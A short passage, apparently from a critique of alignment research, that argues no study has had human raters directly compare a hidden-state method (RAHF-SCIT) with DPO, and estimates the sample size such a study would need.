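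No other published study seems to have had people directly compare a hidden-state method's answers with DPO's, either. Such a study needn't be very large. If RAHF-SCIT's true odds advantage is 1.36, as found on AlpacaEval 1, it would win about 58% of untied comparisons. Detecting that at the 5% level with 80% power would take around 340 untied votes, or about 550 pairs if raters again called about two in five a tie. Liu and colleagues collected 600 ratings but used only 100 of them to compare RAHF-SCIT with DPO.
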